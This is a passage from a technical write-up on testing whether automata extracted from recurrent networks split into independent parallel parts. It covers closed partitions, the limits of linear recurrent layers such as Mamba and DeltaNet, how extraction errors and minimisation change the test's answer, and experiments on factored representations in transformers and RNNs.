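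DeDeo also decomposes an eight-state machine built from similar gates. The top level of its cascade counts modulo three on one symbol and resets on the other. Each of its three states stands for a group of the original states, and two of the original states belong to all three groups. DeDeo treats the top levels of a cascade as a simplified theory of the whole machine, which is reasonable because they run without information from the levels below. But the groups they track don't divide the original states into separate blocks.

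The theorem is more useful for finding out what a network must be able to do. Any cascade for the two-counter machine must contain parts that count modulo two and modulo three, because flip-flops alone cannot count in cycles. A network must therefore be able to count both ways to track the machine.

### What linear recurrent networks can track

Many recent sequence models, including Mamba and DeltaNet, use linear recurrent layers, which computers can run efficiently on long sequences. A layer updates its state by

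H(t) = A(x(t)) H(t−1) + B(x(t)).

The matrices A and B depend on the current input, but the layer does not apply tanh or any other nonlinear function to the previous state. The eigenvalues of A largely determine what such a layer can track. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses vectors along some line, and a pair of non-real eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation. In the standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

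Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network with finite precision and only non-negative real eigenvalues cannot compute parity on strings of every length, however many layers it has. For one layer, the idea is to feed the network a long string of 1s, so that the same matrix A applies at every step. With such eigenvalues, the state either settles or keeps growing, and with finite precision the output eventually stops changing, even though the correct answer alternates with each additional 1.

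An eigenvalue of −1 solves the problem. Let h start at 0, stay the same when the input is 0, and change to 1 − h when the input is 1. Then h always equals the parity of the inputs read so far.

A single layer cannot count modulo three if A has only real eigenvalues, even negative ones, because repeating one symbol eventually leaves the layer with at most two alternating values. Grazzi and colleagues show that with several layers, if the modulus is not a power of two, some product of one layer's matrices must have a non-real eigenvalue. A rotation by 120 degrees has such eigenvalues and returns to its starting point after three steps. Powers of two are an exception because a cascade of parity counters, one per layer, can count modulo them.

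These results also provide a way to check an extracted automaton. Suppose someone extracts the two-counter machine from a standard Mamba network. On strings containing only a's, the machine alternates between accepting and rejecting, which the theorem rules out for this network. The machine must therefore differ from the network on some long strings, however high its fidelity on short ones.

A standard Mamba network could in principle track the bounded counter, though. Grazzi and colleagues cite a result by Sarrof and colleagues that diagonal networks with non-negative eigenvalues can recognise all star-free languages, which are the regular languages that cascades of flip-flops alone can recognise.

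In their experiments, Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of eigenvalues to run from −1 to 1. They trained the models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. These are the best scores from three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
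| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The difference on modular arithmetic fits the theory. Mamba's matrices are diagonal with real eigenvalues, so their products also have real eigenvalues. With the extended range, DeltaNet's matrices can be reflections, and two reflections in a row can make a rotation. Each addition in the task takes two symbols, a number and a sign, so DeltaNet can apply two reflections per addition.

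Grazzi and colleagues also use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to prove that a linear network can recognise any regular language if each of its matrices is a product of enough DeltaNet-style matrices with the extended range. Each layer simulates one machine in the cascade. For a permutation symbol, A is a permutation matrix. For a reset, A is the zero matrix, which erases the old state, and B sets the new one.

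This proves only that suitable weights exist, and a trained network may not use its layers this way. A single layer of the extended DeltaNet fully learned to track rearrangements of five objects when each input was a swap or no change. When an input could be any rearrangement, every model's accuracy fell to zero before the strings reached 30 symbols. One such input can require four swaps, and a DeltaNet layer can make only one per step.

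Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a recurrence with no additive term B:

hᵢ(t) = Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ xₖ(t) hⱼ(t−1).

They prove that it can simulate any finite-state machine. For example, it can use one coordinate per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere. Each symbol then has its own matrix, which moves the 1 according to the transition table. Omlin and Giles's second-order networks work in a similar way, but they squash the result into the range from 0 to 1. The drawback is the number of weights, since W has a billion entries with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 input coordinates.

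Making the matrices diagonal reduces the number of weights but limits what the network can track. The product of diagonal matrices, even complex ones, is the same in any order, so without an additive term the final state cannot depend on the order of the symbols. Such a network can still track the two-counter machine by multiplying one coordinate by −1 for each a and another by e^(2πi/3) for each b. But it cannot track the version in which b advances j only when i is 0, because in that version ab leads from the start state to (1, 0) and ba leads to (1, 1).

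In a diagonal layer, each coordinate updates only from its own previous value and the input, so the layer is a parallel combination of one-coordinate machines even before training. Finding independently updating coordinates in such a layer reflects its architecture more than what it has learned. If the update includes an additive term, the coordinates still update independently, but the order of the symbols can matter, because the layer can reset a coordinate by multiplying it by zero and adding a new value.

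*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats a stack of recurrent layers as a cascade and asks whether the cascade's algebra contains the algebra of the target language. It allows the network to have spare states, as state splitting does. The framework also requires an exact description of the computer's arithmetic, including rounding and overflow.

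Nowak and colleagues show that a diagonal network with non-negative multipliers cannot count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic, but the same architecture can count modulo every even number when it uses unsigned integers. Non-negative multipliers can produce alternation when the arithmetic wraps around. Eight-bit unsigned integers, for example, run from 0 to 255 and then return to 0, so multiplying by 255 has the same effect as multiplying by −1. A network's eigenvalues therefore can't rule out an extracted parity counter unless we also know what arithmetic the network uses.

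## Running the test on an extracted automaton

Extraction produces a transition table, and the closed-partition test works on any complete transition table. Together they make one procedure:

1. Extract an automaton from the trained network, and record which hidden vectors belong to each state.
2. Check the automaton against the network on strings that use every arrow.
3. Delete any state that no string reaches.
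4. Merge each pair of states in turn and find the closed partition that results.
5. Look for two nontrivial closed partitions with product 0. If there are two, coarsen both as far as possible while their product stays 0.
6. Return to the hidden vectors and test whether the network stores the two parts separately.

If the extraction leaves some arrows undefined, the researcher should run the network to fill them in. Filling them in whatever way is convenient can create or hide a dependence, as probably happened in the Atari machines that Danesh and colleagues studied.

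The parts may be almost as large as the whole. Suppose the two-counter machine ignores a's and b's until it has read ten c's, and ignores c's after that, which gives it 16 states. A result by Gaži and Rovan implies that, after coarsening, its only parallel decomposition has parts with 12 and 13 states, because each part also has to count the c's. Applying the test only to the six states used after the tenth c recovers the two small counters.

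No published study appears to have computed the closed partitions of an automaton extracted from a trained recurrent network. The closest analysis, *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (Dehghani, 2026), applies Krohn–Rhodes theory to hand-specified models of brain circuits. It combines a four-state model of gain control with an eight-state model of competition between two groups of neurons, and looks for sets of states that some input string rearranges reversibly. When the two circuits ran without interacting, there were 34 such sets, and none of the rearrangements changed both circuits' states at once. When the winner of the competition set the gain, 35 of 57 sets had rearrangements that changed both.

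Extraction studies could copy the uncoupled pair as a control by training a network on two machines known to be independent and checking that the procedure finds them. However, the absence of joint cycles does not prove independence. Dehghani tried every way of letting the winner set the gain, and 254 of the 65,532 maps that coupled the circuits produced no joint cycle.

### One wrong arrow

The exact test does not tolerate extraction errors. Suppose the automaton extracted from the two-counter network has one wrong arrow, so that b leads from (0, 0) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). In the arbitrary names used earlier, b now leads from P to T instead of R.

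The partition by i is still closed, because R and T are in the same block, but the partition by j is not. P and S both have j = 0, but b now takes P to T, where j is 2, and S to U, where j is 1. Merging P and S therefore requires merging T and U, and further mergers follow until all six states are in one block. Merging any other pair of states with different values of i has the same result, while merging any pair with the same i produces the partition by i. The partition by i is therefore the only nontrivial closed partition, so the automaton decomposes serially but not in parallel.

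In this case, a fidelity check would catch the mistake before anyone ran the test. The faulty automaton accepts bb, which the network rejects, and the two agree on only about 76% of long random strings.

In a larger machine, a single wrong arrow can change the test's answer from yes to no while barely affecting fidelity. Suppose that one of the ten-parity machine's 10,240 arrows is wrong, so that in the state where all ten counts are odd, the first symbol flips the second parity as well as the first. Fewer than one in 200 random strings of 50 symbols would use that arrow, so fidelity on such strings is above 99.5%. But every closed partition that merges any states must now merge states that differ only in the second parity. No two nontrivial closed partitions can then have product 0, so the machine no longer has a parallel decomposition.

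Random strings are therefore a poor check before this test. A better check uses the observation table from L*. For the two-counter machine, it takes one string per state, chosen to reach that state, and extends each string by each symbol. With the empty string, this gives 13 histories. The check then appends each of the continuations ε, a, b, ab, bb and abb to every history. These distinguish the six states because each leads to acceptance from exactly one of them. If the network agrees with the automaton in all 78 cases, either the automaton is exact or the network distinguishes more than six classes of histories. The same check on the ten-parity machine takes about 10.5 million short strings, which is feasible for a small network.

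### Counting the violations

One could count how often a partition fails to be closed instead of testing only whether it is closed. This means checking, for each symbol and each pair of states in the same block, whether the two successors share a block. The partition by j has three blocks of two states, so with two symbols there are six checks. In the faulty automaton, one of the six fails.

This count is only an illustration. Six states can be sorted into three pairs in 15 ways. The partition by j fails the fewest checks, one of six, but five others fail only two, so the margin is small. Failure counts are also hard to compare between partitions of different shapes. A partition that merges only P and R fails one check, the same number as the partition by j, but it has only two checks.

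A failed check shows that two arrows are inconsistent, here the b arrows from P and S, but not which one is wrong. Redirecting P's arrow to R restores the two counters. Redirecting S's arrow to Q also makes both partitions closed, but then no string reaches R or U, and the remaining four states form the automaton for the fifth Tomita language. Someone who repaired the table only to make it decompose could easily end up with two parity counters, one of which the network does not have. The network's output on bb shows that the error is in P's arrow.

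The theory of Markov chains has a more developed notion of an almost closed partition. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities. Write p(x, B) for the total probability of moving from state x into block B. The chain is lumpable with respect to a partition if

p(x, B) = p(y, B)

for every block B and all states x and y that share a block. The blocks then form a smaller Markov chain. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) calls a chain ε-lumpable if these probabilities never differ by more than ε, and credits the idea to Buchholz (1994). *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) describes such a chain informally as "not too far" from lumpable.

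For a single input symbol, an automaton is a Markov chain whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A partition is closed exactly when it is lumpable for every symbol, and any violation has the maximum error of 1. The error can fall between 0 and 1 only if the symbols are random. When a and b are equally likely, the faulty automaton moves from P to the block with j = 2 half the time and never moves there from S, so the error is 0.5. If b makes up only 1% of the input, the error falls to 0.01, even though the automaton has the same wrong arrow.

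Averaging over symbols can hide a violation completely. In the automaton for the fifth Tomita language, if we group the two states in which exactly one count is odd and leave the other two states on their own, then from either grouped state, one symbol leads to the state with both counts even and the other to the state with both odd. If the symbols are equally likely, the chain is exactly lumpable. But the partition is not closed, because the symbol a leads from one grouped state to the state with both counts even and from the other to the state with both odd. A search for independent parts should therefore measure the error for each symbol separately. This would suit the weighted automata of Zhang and colleagues, whose arrows already carry a probability for each symbol.

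*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) proves an error bound for partitions that are "almost exactly lumpable". This version of approximate lumpability does not match closed partitions, because it compares the probabilities of arriving at two states, while closure concerns only where states go next.

A small number of violations also does not guarantee a good approximation over time. Suppose a separate three-state counter, which adds one for every b, runs alongside the faulty automaton. Each time the automaton uses the wrong arrow, the difference between their counts shifts by one, and nothing corrects it. On long random strings, the counter matches the automaton's value of j only a third of the time, no better than chance. In a machine that regularly resets, the same error would soon disappear.

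### What minimisation removes

Minimisation can remove a parallel decomposition, just as it removed the bounded counter's serial one. Gaži and Rovan's example is the language of strings with an even number of a's followed by an even number of b's. Its minimal automaton has five states. Two record the parity of the a's, two record the parity of the b's once the b's have started, and the last is a sink for strings that can't be extended to one in the language.

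The following six-state automaton accepts the same language but keeps counting b's after a string has failed:

| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| Even a's so far (start, accepting) | Odd a's | Odd b's |
| Odd a's so far | Even a's | Failed, odd b's |
| Even b's (accepting) | Failed, even b's | Odd b's |
| Odd b's | Failed, odd b's | Even b's |
| Failed, even b's | Failed, even b's | Failed, odd b's |
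| Failed, odd b's | Failed, odd b's | Failed, even b's |

This automaton splits into two parallel parts. A two-state part records the parity of the b's. A four-state part records whether the string has broken the rules of order and a-parity and, if not, whether the b's have started and, if they haven't, whether the number of a's is even. Minimization merges the two failed states into one sink that doesn't record the parity of the b's, so that parity can no longer be updated independently. The pair test shows that every closed partition other than 0 merges the two states that count b's, so the minimal automaton has no parallel decomposition.

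The same thing can happen whenever one part of a machine can reach a dead state, as with the two checkers for aa and bb.

Gaži and Rovan also prove a condition under which minimisation is safe. Let ρ be the partition that groups the equivalent states of the original automaton, and let π₁ and π₂ be the closed partitions of a parallel decomposition. If the lattice of closed partitions is distributive, then

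(ρ + π₁) · (ρ + π₂) = ρ + (π₁ · π₂) = ρ.

The partitions ρ + π₁ and ρ + π₂ therefore separate every pair of states that minimisation keeps apart, and they give a decomposition of the minimal automaton whose parts are no larger than before. (A part may shrink to a single state, in which case the decomposition becomes trivial.)

The six-state example breaks this rule. In it, ρ merges only the two failed states. If π₁ is the partition for the four-state part, it already merges those states, so ρ + π₁ is just π₁. But π₂, the partition by the parity of the b's, separates them, so adding ρ joins its two blocks into one. The left side of the equation is then π₁, which does not equal ρ because it also merges the two states that count b's.

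Minimisation does not affect decomposition by intersection, which depends only on the language. The language in the example is still the intersection of the languages of the two-state and four-state parts. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) searches for such sets of small automata directly from strings labelled as accepted or rejected. It turns the search into a logic problem for a standard solver and looks for solutions in which no automaton can shrink unless another grows. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) makes that problem smaller by replacing the prefix tree of examples with a much smaller automaton.

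A trained network could supply the labels, which would avoid the shared-sink problem. But automata whose intersection fits a finite set of strings may misclassify other strings, and this search does not connect their states to the network's hidden vectors.

### What leftover copies add

Skipping minimisation causes the opposite problem, because redundant states can create a decomposition that has nothing to do with the task. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe had many such states, especially for short histories. Take the simplest case, in which the empty history keeps its own state:

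| State | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Even | Odd |
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

Merging Start with Even gives a closed partition, since the two states have the same successors. Merging Even with Odd gives another. The product of these partitions is 0 and their sum is 1, so the automaton splits into a parity counter and a machine that records whether anything has been read. The true two-state automaton for parity does not decompose.

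Yoeli's condition for an exact direct product exposes this case, because two parts with two states each should give four states instead of three. It misses others, such as an automaton that records both the parity and the last symbol, which has four states and splits exactly into two parts. The network may really store the last symbol, since its hidden state can easily retain a trace of the latest input, but this has no effect on its answers.

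States that no string reaches are just as misleading. A majority vote can leave a cluster without any incoming arrows. If such a state is added to the counter modulo five, it has the same successor as one of the five original states and so duplicates that state. The test then reports a parallel decomposition into the counter itself and a two-state machine that never changes state, although the counter is indivisible. Deleting the unreachable state removes the problem. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) note in *Modular Decomposition of Hierarchical Finite State Machines* that unreachable states can be ignored without loss of generality.

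It makes sense to run the test before and after minimisation. If both automata have the same parallel decomposition, neither a shared sink nor a leftover copy can explain it. A decomposition that appears only before minimisation could be a product structure that minimisation removed, as in Gaži and Rovan's example, or a by-product of redundant states. The algebra alone does not determine which of these a network uses, and the answer may differ between networks trained on the same task. Van Rossem and Saxe similarly suggest that different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm.

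### From the automaton's parts to the network's parts

Even a perfect extraction is evidence only that the automaton factors, not that the network stores the factors separately. A network can implement two counters with any six distinct points in its hidden space, as long as its update moves each point to the correct successor. The points need not form a grid, and no group of units has to correspond to either counter.

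Modularity scores for neural networks typically divide the units into groups and measure whether connections are stronger within groups than between them. Existing scores disagree, so they are not a reliable shortcut for this test. On the same network, a score based on weight sizes can indicate significant modularity while one based on derivatives indicates none.

Such scores also do not measure independent updating. In a linear network, a change of coordinates like the one in MIPS can alter the score without altering the computation. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) divides trained networks by isolating the parts responsible for each output label. These modules need not match factors either, because two labels can depend on the same counter.

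A more direct test starts with the closed partitions and trains a decoder for each factor. For the two-counter network, one decoder would predict i from the hidden vector and the other would predict j, both tested on histories not used in training. Michalenko and colleagues chose their groups of states by how well a decoder could recognise them. Here the transition table determines the groups, and the decoder only checks whether the hidden vectors reflect them.

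Accurate decoding is necessary but weak evidence. A network could have six hidden units, one for each state, with the current state's unit at 1 and the others at 0. The sum of the units for P, R and T shows whether i is 0, so a linear decoder can recover i perfectly, but a linear decoder can also perfectly recover any other grouping of the six states. Only one of the ten ways to divide the states into two groups of three corresponds to a counter. Decoding accuracy for the real factors should therefore be compared with accuracy for arbitrary groupings of the same size.

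An intervention would give stronger evidence. The researcher takes a hidden vector, replaces the component that represents i with the same component from another history, and lets the network continue. If the network stores the factors separately, i should continue from its new value and j should continue as it would have without the replacement.

The small network from the section on clustering would pass the test. Its first unit holds the parity of the a's and its second holds the count of the b's. After the string b, the units are near 0.1 and 0.6, which is state R. Changing the first unit to 0.9 gives the vector for U. The network should then accept only abb out of the six continuations used for checking arrows, whereas before the change it accepted only bb.

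In the network with one unit per state, we flip i by starting from the vector for R and making the smallest change that reverses the difference between the total for P, R and T and the total for the other three units. The new vector has 2/3 in the unit for R, 1/3 in those for S, U and Q, and −1/3 in those for P and T. The decoders read i = 1 and j = 1, as intended. If each symbol moves the values between units according to the transition table, the decoded i and j also remain correct after any string.

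However, the network's answers are wrong. If it accepts when the unit for P ends above 0.5, it still accepts bb and rejects abb, as it did before the intervention. The output depends on a combination of i and j, and the intervention didn't change the part of the vector that stores that combination. The decoders alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, so the test has to include the network's answers.

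A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the network may combine the factors or the researcher may have replaced the wrong component. The new vector may also lie far from any that the network normally produces, and the network's behaviour there is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs. One useful control is to swap the component for i between two histories that have the same i. If this disturbs the network's behaviour, the component contains more than i.

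## Experiments that look for separate factors in a network's state

Testing whether a network stores two factors separately requires knowing what the factors are. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) therefore generated their own training data. They ran five small random processes side by side, merged the outputs into one stream of symbols, and trained networks to predict the next symbol. They then measured whether the networks' internal vectors represented each process separately. Most of the networks were transformers, which do not carry a hidden state from step to step, but some were RNNs.

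### Beliefs in place of states

Three of the five processes are copies of Mess3, a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves at random between finitely many states and emits a symbol at every step. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot be sure of the current state and can at best assign a probability to each state. These probabilities are called the observer's belief.

Mess3 has three states and three symbols. In the main experiment, it stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2. An observer who initially gives each state a probability of one third updates these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after seeing the symbol 0. A second 0 raises the first probability to about 0.73.

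In general, let T(x) be the matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another while emitting x. The belief η, written as a row of numbers, then changes by

η(t) = η(t−1) T(x) / c,

where c makes the entries add up to 1. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions for everything that follows, so beliefs do for prediction what automaton states do for recognition. But a belief can take infinitely many values, and in general no finite automaton tracks it exactly.

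The other two processes, called Bloch Walk, have four symbols each. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate them, but a vector of three numbers with a similar update rule can track them.

Shai and colleagues call processes conditionally independent if, for every symbol x, the matrix for the whole system is a tensor product of smaller ones:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ …

Each entry of the large matrix is then the product of one entry from each small matrix. If the beliefs about the processes start out independent, each belief can be updated using only its own previous value and the symbol.

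This is the random counterpart of a parallel decomposition. In the two-counter machine, every probability is 0 or 1. The matrix for a combines a flip of i with no change to j, and the matrix for b combines no change to i with a step of j. For a deterministic machine, the condition holds exactly when the machine is a direct product of its parts, as in Yoeli's stronger condition.

### Ten dimensions or 242

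A network could store beliefs about several factors in two ways. Take two factors with two states each, and let p and q be the probabilities that they are in their first states. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the four combinations:

pq, p(1−q), (1−p)q, (1−p)(1−q).

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, these are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. They must add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores only p and q, which takes two. If the factors have d₁, d₂ and so on up to d_N states, the joint representation needs

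d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

dimensions, and the factored one needs

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

For the two-counter machine, the joint representation has five dimensions and the factored one has three. The network with one unit per state uses all five, because its six possible vectors are the joint representation's six beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state. Shai and colleagues used five processes with three dimensions each, so the joint representation has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one has 5 × 2 = 10.

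Shai and colleagues also tested whether each factor had its own directions. A low dimension alone does not show that a network keeps factors apart, because the points can still lie in any arrangement.

### What the transformers learned

At each step, the five processes emit one symbol each, and every combination of symbols has its own token, so the vocabulary has 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The network receives only an arbitrary number for each token, with no indication that token 347, for example, stands for five separate symbols.

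The main transformers had four layers and internal vectors of 120 numbers. Shai and colleagues counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variation in these vectors. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterwards. The theory predicts 10 for a factored representation and about 135 for a joint one (fewer than its 242 dimensions, because some vary very little). Vectors of 120 numbers could not have held the full joint representation, so transformers with vectors of 480 numbers gave stronger evidence. They had ample room for it and still used the factored form.

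Linear regression on the vectors recovered the belief about each of the five processes. A joint representation also allows this, so the result alone does not distinguish the two forms.

To find each factor's directions, Shai and colleagues fixed the symbols of four processes, varied those of the fifth, and recorded how the vectors changed. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, while all the sets together spanned 12. They read this as approximate orthogonality, meaning that the directions for different factors are nearly at right angles. But the dimensions of two lines also add up when the lines meet at a narrow angle, so the count shows only that the factors share few directions. Better evidence comes from a measure of overlap,

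overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the k angles between two factors' sets of directions. The overlap is 0 at right angles and 1 if one set lies within the other. For all ten pairs of factors, it fell sharply during training when the comparison used the two main directions of each factor.

The separation was already present in the vectors the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, the number required for five separate alphabets, with two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet.

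### Dependent and noisy factors

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process set the transition probabilities of the next. Each token revealed all five symbols, so an observer could still update its belief about each process separately. The transformer again used about ten dimensions, even though these beliefs were correlated.

In the third experiment, Shai and colleagues broke conditional independence by swapping the token for a random one with probability ε. The beliefs then no longer factor. Suppose, for example, that two factors have two equally likely states each, that a genuine token reveals both states, and that with probability 0.2 a random one of the four possible tokens replaces it. After the token for "first state, first state", the four combinations have probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so each factor has a 0.9 probability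 of being in its first state. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which underestimates the chance that both factors are in their second state. If the token was noise, it was uninformative about both factors at once, and a factored representation cannot store that connection.

At every noise level, the transformers first compressed their vectors to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to ten when ε was 0.05 or lower. When ε was 0.1 or higher, they gradually added dimensions and improved their predictions. Even at ε = 0.5, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

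Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions worse. Another explanation is that the separate beliefs account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, so a network that learns the most useful directions first would learn them early without any preference for factors. The evidence from the noisy runs also consists mainly of counts of dimensions, which do not show what the directions represent. The experiment with wide transformers and independent factors is stronger evidence for the bias, because factored and unfactored representations would have predicted equally well.

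### The recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues also trained two-layer simple RNNs and LSTMs with 32, 64 or 256 units on the five independent processes. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the 32-unit RNN, as in the transformers. The figure was about 16 for the 64-unit RNN, and the 32-unit LSTM was similar. The 256-unit RNN was large enough to hold the joint representation, but its variance was distributed much more like that of the factored representation. Linear maps recovered all five beliefs from every network.

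RNNs seem to factor too, but less cleanly than transformers. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from how the networks train or from a weaker bias toward factoring. For RNNs, they report variance and linear readouts but not how much the factors' directions overlap, so the evidence that these directions are at right angles comes only from transformers.

These trained recurrent networks have known factors, which makes them the closest existing case to the test in the previous section, but the experiments differ from that test in three ways. The researchers supplied the factors, whereas the closed-partition test derives them from a transition table. The measurements are approximate and cover only sampled sequences. Nobody replaced one factor's component in a hidden vector to check whether the others would still update the same way. That check matters because a network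 that tracks each belief accurately must have components that follow separate rules on ordinary data, but it could still use redundant information in one component to compute another.

The training data also made factoring unusually easy to discover. Every token specifies one symbol for each of the five processes, so the vocabulary is a product of five alphabets. A counter modulo six splits into counters modulo two and three, but both advance on the same symbol, so the input symbols do not indicate the split. The experiments do not show whether a network would store those two counters separately.

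### Splitting a transducer by its statistics

Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, developed a theory for discovering how the parts of a system depend on each other. Their basic object is a transducer, a machine with a memory that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. Its rule is a table of probabilities,

P(output y, next memory r′ | input x, current memory r).

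A transducer's memory may have infinitely many states. If it has finitely many and every probability is 0 or 1, the transducer is an ordinary deterministic machine with outputs. We can combine two transducers by letting the second read the inputs and outputs of the first. The second has no access to the first one's memory unless the first outputs it, which is the main difference from the cascades in Krohn–Rhodes theory.

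Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer stores the horizontal position. It adds one for "right" and subtracts one for "left", stops at the edges, and ignores the other two actions. A second does the same for the vertical position. A third reads both positions and outputs a reward, and may have its own memory. The two position transducers run in parallel, and the reward transducer follows them in series.

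The closed-partition test would find the same split of the position. On a three-by-three grid, grouping the nine positions by column gives a closed partition, because every action moves all the positions in a column to the same column. Grouping them by row gives another. The product of the two partitions is 0 and their sum is 1. If a wall in the middle row blocks movement between the first two columns, "right" moves some positions out of the first column but not others, so the partition by column is no longer closed. The partition by row is still closed, so the machine decomposes serially, with the vertical position first.

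In the grid example, Boyd and colleagues knew the rules and wrote down the parts. For cases where the structure is unknown, they define two measures based on conditional mutual information. The quantity I[A; B | C] is the average amount of information B provides about A once C is known, and it is zero if B adds nothing to what C provides.

The first measure, acausality, uses only inputs X and outputs Y:

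AC(X ⇒ Y) = Σₜ I[outputs before t; inputs from t on | inputs before t].

If X drives Y, earlier outputs cannot depend on later inputs except through the earlier inputs. Boyd and colleagues prove that the acausality is zero exactly when some transducer could turn X into Y. Suppose X is a series of fair coin flips and Y repeats it one step late. The acausality from X to Y is zero. From Y to X, each output would have to match the input that arrives one step later, so every step after the first adds one bit. If Y repeats X without delay, the acausality is zero in both directions and cannot be used to tell which drives the other.

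The second measure, intransducibility, tests whether a particular variable R can serve as the transducer's memory:

f(X ⇒ Y | R) = Σₜ I[memory after t and outputs from t on; everything before t | inputs from t on, memory at t].

The measure is zero exactly when the past doesn't help predict the output once the current memory and the coming inputs are known. In the two-counter machine, let the letters be the input and let j be both the memory and the output. The measure is then zero, because the next j depends only on the current j and the letter. If the machine is changed so that b advances j only when i is 0, the measure becomes positive, because earlier letters give information about i, which helps predict j. Testing whether the measure is zero is therefore close to testing whether the partition by j is closed.

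The two questions can have different answers because intransducibility depends on which histories occur, while the substitution property does not depend on the starting state or on how often each input occurs. Suppose the counter modulo four always starts at 0 and reads its only symbol. Its path is fixed, so no part of the path carries information about another, and intransducibility is zero for the higher binary digit alone. That digit's update still depends on the lower digit. With a random starting count, intransducibility is positive because the higher digit's previous value reveals whether a carry is coming.

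### From measures to modules

The decomposition algorithm starts with a list of observable and hidden variables. It looks for the smallest group that the remaining observable variables can drive with zero intransducibility, provided that the remaining hidden variables can serve as memory for what is left. It makes that group the last module in the chain and repeats the search on the rest. A second version uses acausality when only observable variables are available. Several groups may tie for the smallest, so the result can depend on which one the algorithm takes first.

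Boyd and colleagues apply these steps to an imaginary Mars rover. The camera image and the rover's position separate first. Battery charge and internal temperature stay together, since heating drains the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature. The weather forms its own module. The paper assumes these dependencies and does not estimate any of them from data.

The algorithm groups the variables it is given but does not create new ones. It can find that i and j update separately if it receives them as separate variables, but it cannot divide a single variable with the values P to U. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge this difference from Krohn–Rhodes theory, which does break up a single process. This limitation also makes the method hard to apply to the units of an RNN, because a factor may be spread over many units. The wrong coordinates can make independent parts look coupled,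 as with the badly chosen bits in binary addition.

Boyd and colleagues prove that combining two minimal predictive transducers gives the minimal one for the combined system. This is compatible with the finding that minimisation can destroy a parallel decomposition, because their theorem keeps both machines' outputs visible, while a DFA gives a single yes or no. For two machines that check a string, one for aa and the other for bb, all eight reachable pairs of states remain distinguishable if an observer can see both answers. If the observer sees only one combined answer, five of the eight merge into a sink. A network trained to output each factor's answer would therefore be a better subject for extraction than one trained on the combined answer.

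Boyd and colleagues' results are all proofs or worked illustrations. They analysed no trained network and say that testing trained models is a priority for future work. Estimating either measure requires probabilities for long histories, which may be intractable to compute. The theory also excludes feedback between modules, so two parts that each take the other's output as input must count as one module.

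### Groups in models of brain circuits

Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs*, explains how the brain-circuit models from the previous section become finite machines. The first is divisive normalisation, in which a group of neurons reduces its response according to its overall activity. The model has four activity levels s and four input levels d, both from 0 to 3, and updates by

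s′ = round(2d / (2 + s)).

In the second circuit, two groups of neurons compete and share a source of inhibition. The two groups and the inhibition are each either on or off, so the circuit has eight states. A component turns on if its weighted inputs reach a threshold. The four possible inputs drive neither group, only the first, only the second, or both.

Under any constant input, both machines settle into a fixed state, but changing inputs can produce a reversible operation. In the normalisation machine, the inputs 3, 3, 1 take level 0 to 3, then 1, then 1 again, and take level 1 to 2, then 2 again, then 0. The string therefore swaps levels 0 and 1, and repeating it swaps them back. Swapping and doing nothing form a group with two elements, the same group as a parity counter's.

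Dehghani calculated the effect of every possible input string and used the software package SgpDec to find the groups that a Krohn–Rhodes cascade needs. The table lists them as counters:

| System | States | Different effects of input strings | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 4 | 24 | One modulo 2 |
| Competition | 8 | 326 | Two modulo 2 |
| Both, uncoupled | 32 | 576 | Three modulo 2 |
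| Normalisation sets the input to competition | 32 | 3,149 | One modulo 4, four modulo 2 |
| Competition sets the input to normalisation | 32 | 3,084 | Five modulo 2 |
| Each sets the other's input simultaneously | 32 | 9 | One modulo 3 |
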